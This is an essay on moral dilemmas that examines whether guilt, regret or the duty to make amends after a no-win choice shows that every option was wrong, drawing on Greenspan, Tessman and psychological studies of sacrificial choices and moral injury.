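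Suppose Bill had said that he regretted Johnny's death, but had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. He would be right about his responsibility, but he would seem cold. We react to this version of Bill much as we would to a Sophie who felt no guilt, yet Bill did no wrong. Our reaction is therefore not a reliable sign of wrongdoing.

*Guilt Without Fault* (2025) argues that guilt like Bill's cannot be justified. On this account, people naturally feel guilty when they find they have done something they care deeply about not doing. Those who cause harm without fault are therefore bound to feel guilty unless they abandon their basic moral commitments. A believer in dilemmas could welcome this account because it preserves the premise that guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing. But then Sophie's guilt, like Bill's, might be unjustified even though a decent person could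 not avoid feeling it.

One difference between them is that Sophie acts deliberately, but so does the medic, who has nothing to feel guilty about. A more promising difference is that the medic hurts the soldier for the soldier's own good, while the child Sophie gives up gains nothing from her choice. This may be a good reason to think that she wrongs the child, but it concerns what she owes the child and can be given without mentioning guilt.

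People can also feel guilty about things they don't believe are wrong. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes a man who no longer thinks it wrong to eat pork or mix meat with dairy, but who may still feel a little guilty when he orders a Cuban sandwich. On what the paper calls the received account, he *construes* the meal as wrong without believing that it is.

Even pretending to do harm can be unpleasant. In *Moral Dilemmas*, a handbook chapter on the psychological research, Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Guy Kahane describe an experiment by Cushman and colleagues (2012) in which people showed strong physiological signs of aversion to acts such as shooting someone with a fake gun. If bad feelings arise whenever an act resembles something normally wrong, Sophie would have them whether or not she faced a dilemma.

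Owing somebody amends is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than guilt is. W. D. Ross noted that people who rightly break a trivial promise in order to help someone in need can still owe amends. In Simon Blackburn's example, which involves no moral conflict, a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda will probably encourage Belinda and give her some tips, which is only decent.

Adam Smith went further and separated atonement from guilt. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother, Jocasta, without knowing who they were. Smith called such people "in the highest degree piacular", meaning that they needed to atone, but said they were not at all guilty. Sayre-McCord points out that someone who denies that moral dilemmas exist could accept that people sometimes have to atone whatever they do.

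### Greenspan's defence of guilt

Greenspan and Tessman have both written books about moral emotion and dilemmas, and neither seems to rely on the argument in its simple form.

According to the publisher's description, Greenspan's *Practical Guilt* (1995) treats dilemmas as a possible result of social rules that are simple enough to teach. "Keep your promises" is easier to teach than a rule with a long list of exceptions, but it can forbid everything someone in David's position can do. Greenspan holds that a prohibition nobody can obey can still have a point, even though it can't move anyone to act differently, because emotion can substitute for action. David can't keep both promises, but he can feel guilty about the one he breaks. This gives Vallentyne a possible reply to the objection that a prohibition with no permissible alternative guides action no better than a weak obligation does.

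Greenspan defends guilt using a "nonjudgmentalist" account of emotion, on which a person can feel guilty without judging that they have done wrong. This helps answer the charge that the argument assumes its conclusion, because we can call the student's feeling guilt without first saying that he believes he did wrong. But it also weakens the inference from guilt to wrongdoing, since guilt without that belief may be appropriate even when the person has done nothing wrong. In any case, Greenspan seems to argue in the other direction, from rules that forbid every option to guilt as a suitable response.

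In an earlier paper, *Guilt and Virtue*, Greenspan (1994) holds that perfect virtue seems to require guilt in response to a dilemma. This sounds odd, since a perfectly virtuous person should have nothing to feel guilty about. But Greenspan distinguishes a person's character from their record of moral action, so Sophie could have a faultless character and still have a wrong on her record.

Greenspan also justifies guilt differently from blame of other people. It might therefore be appropriate for Sophie to feel guilty but inappropriate for anyone else to blame her. That would only partly answer Sayre-McCord's complaint that dilemmas unfairly treat a victim as a wrongdoer, because guilt is painful and Sophie would still have to suffer it for something she couldn't avoid.

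### Tessman's defence of unavoidable failure

Tessman gives up the claim that guilt is appropriate. In her 2016 reply to critics, she writes that guilt is "not exactly right" for an unavoidable failure, and that she instead feels "a pained recognition of the failure". A profile published by Binghamton University, where she teaches, also reports that she considers guilt inappropriate when no correct action is possible. The publisher's description of her book *When doing the right thing is impossible* is less precise. It gives the example of a doctor in a flooded hospital who must either abandon patients to die alone and in pain or give them a lethal injection without their consent, and it says the doctor will remain "burdened by guilt" either way.

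If the argument appeals to recognition rather than guilt, it is even easier to accuse of assuming its conclusion, because people can only recognise a failure that happened. Tessman's own case for unavoidable failure depends instead on the value of judging certain things without reasoning about them.

Tessman takes from Williams the example of a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger, and who stops to consider whether morality permits him to favour his wife. Williams said that the man has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that he would simply save her. Tessman thinks that for people who love in this way, failing to protect the person they love is *unthinkable*, meaning that they must not even consider whether it could be justified. A mother who reasoned that she couldn't save both children, and so wasn't required to, would already be considering it. Tessman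 argues that the principle that "ought" implies "can" enters moral judgment only through such reasoning, so ruling out impossible requirements would mean ruling out the kind of love that forbids it.

An opponent can agree that a loving mother wouldn't reason this way and still think the reasoning is correct. Similarly, it may be better not to calculate a friend's odds of recovery while sitting at their bedside, but the odds are the same either way.

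Tessman has a reply, because she doesn't believe in moral facts that are independent of people's judgments. In her view, people construct morality partly through the intuitive judgments they are confident in. On this view, a mother's sense that she must save both children helps make saving both a requirement, and a psychological explanation of that sense doesn't discredit it. Tessman accepts that this process can produce both the judgment that someone must do the impossible and the principle that "ought" implies "can", although the two are inconsistent.

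This position is coherent, but it makes the argument much less useful against someone who thinks moral truth doesn't depend on what people have confidence in. Tessman also acknowledges a danger in protecting some intuitions from question, since ideology can shape them and groups can come to see other people as threats to what they hold sacred.

### How people judge no-win choices

Psychologists have asked people how they would feel after either choice, as testing McConnell's claims requires. In *Will I Regret It?*, Pletti, Lotto and colleagues (2016) gave 51 young adults cases in which they could kill one person to save several others. In some cases the death was a side effect. For example, a firefighter can save six people from smoke by closing fire doors that will trap a seventh. In others the death was the means, as when a researcher pushes someone off an observation tower so that a lion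 will leave four people alone. Participants chose an option and rated their feelings from 0 to 6, then rated how they would have felt if they had chosen the other.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were for killing than for letting people die. The study measured two kinds of regret because Italian has different terms for them.

| Feeling | Death as a side effect | Death as the means |
|---|---|---|
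| Guilt | +0.43 | +1.79 |
| Shame | +0.61 | +2.25 |
| Regret about acting | −0.03 (not significant) | +1.21 |
| Regret about not acting | −0.53 | +0.49 |

Participants chose to kill about 82 per cent of the time when the death was a side effect, even though on average they associated killing with more guilt than letting die. They chose to kill about 23 per cent of the time when the death was the means. Within each kind of case, the more guilt they associated with killing compared with letting die, the less likely they were to kill. Participants weren't asked which options were wrong, and the study didn't include cases like Sophie's, in which the same duty supports both options.

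Guilt and regret about not acting differed in opposite directions in the side-effect cases, so people evidently distinguish them, but they may not do so as philosophers do. In *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret*, Wagner, Handke and colleagues (2012) cite studies in which people described typical situations of guilt and of regret. Guilt, unlike regret, was specific to choices involving other people. If the medic uses the word this way, she might say that she felt guilty simply because she had hurt somebody. So people who report guilt in an experiment may not believe they have done wrong.

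Regret can also be *affective*, which is feeling bad about a decision, or *cognitive*, which is thinking that one should have decided differently. In *(How) Do you regret killing one to save five?*, Goldstein-Greenwood, Conway and colleagues (2020) found that people who chose to kill one person to save others generally felt worse about their decision than those who refused, but were less inclined to change it. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane think that feeling bad without wishing one had chosen otherwise is an especially good sign of the residue philosophers expect from a dilemma. But the medic would react the same way, so this reaction doesn't distinguish someone who faced a dilemma from someone who did the right thing with terrible consequences.

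A few researchers have asked people about wrongness directly. Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012), in *Hamilton vs. Kant*, asked 1,290 people whether they would kill one person to save five, when all six were strangers, friends or brothers. Participants were more willing to kill a friend or brother than a stranger. According to Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, people in that study sometimes judged both options wrong when the questions allowed it. Royzman and colleagues (2015), however, found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge both options permissible. So ordinary people disagree about such cases much as philosophers do. The link with reflection may slightly favour the opponents of dilemmas, though people who reflect more can still be mistaken.

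Some soldiers have faced choices closer to Sophie's. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane quote two from a study of moral injury by Molendijk (2018). One, a Dutch veteran, remembered terrified refugees crowding towards a compound that couldn't hold them all. He had used a wheelbarrow to move people who had passed out. He concluded, "So yes, you always do the wrong thing." The other, a nurse in Afghanistan, was giving life-saving treatment when orders came to leave, and he had to remove the patient's drip and oxygen mask. He had taken one oath as a soldier and another as a nurse. He kept the soldier's oath and felt guilty, although he believed he had made the best decision he could.

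Demaree-Cotton and Kahane take these accounts to describe the experience of what they call "ultimate" dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. The accounts are good evidence that people can feel, after a real choice, that every option was wrong. But an opponent can accept everything the nurse says about his guilt and still hold that he acted rightly.

### Which dilemmas guilt would establish

If the argument worked, it would establish prohibition dilemmas. Guilt is a response to having done something forbidden, and the conclusion is that every option is wrong. It doesn't follow that any option was strongly obligatory, because a strongly obligatory act must be permissible. The argument also doesn't rely on agglomeration or the principle that "ought" implies "can".

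One could instead describe guilt as a response to an unmet obligation. If David calls his wife, he feels guilty about not calling his friend. But guilt does not match weak obligation. When all three of David's options are wrong, calling nobody is also weakly obligatory, yet it would be absurd for him to feel guilty about failing to call nobody. He feels guilty only about breaking promises. His guilt therefore fits Horty's conflict account better, because that account includes a duty to make each call but no duty to call nobody.

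So what a person feels guilty about may suggest why an option was wrong, if it was. But this doesn't sort Sartre's student and Sophie into different types, because the argument's conclusion in both cases is that every option was wrong.

### Loss without wrongdoing

A conflict of values can leave regret even when no obligations conflict. Someone who chooses law over the clarinet may miss music for the rest of her life. She may wish she could have had both careers without thinking that music would have been the better one. But she has wronged nobody by becoming a lawyer, so she owes no apology and has no reason to feel guilty.

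The same can be true when the values are moral. A donor who gives to famine relief may regret doing nothing for political prisoners, without having wronged them. But if Sartre's student leaves, he owes his mother at least an explanation, even if leaving is permissible. He may also regret giving up his life at home, and might find it hard to tell this regret from guilt.

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane credit Martha Nussbaum with the idea that incomparable values could explain the special tragedy of dilemmas. On this view, a person has to make a sacrifice that no benefit can make up for, because the benefits can't be compared with what is lost. That may explain why the student's regret would last, but it doesn't explain why he should feel guilty, because the lawyer's success may also be incomparable with the music she gave up.
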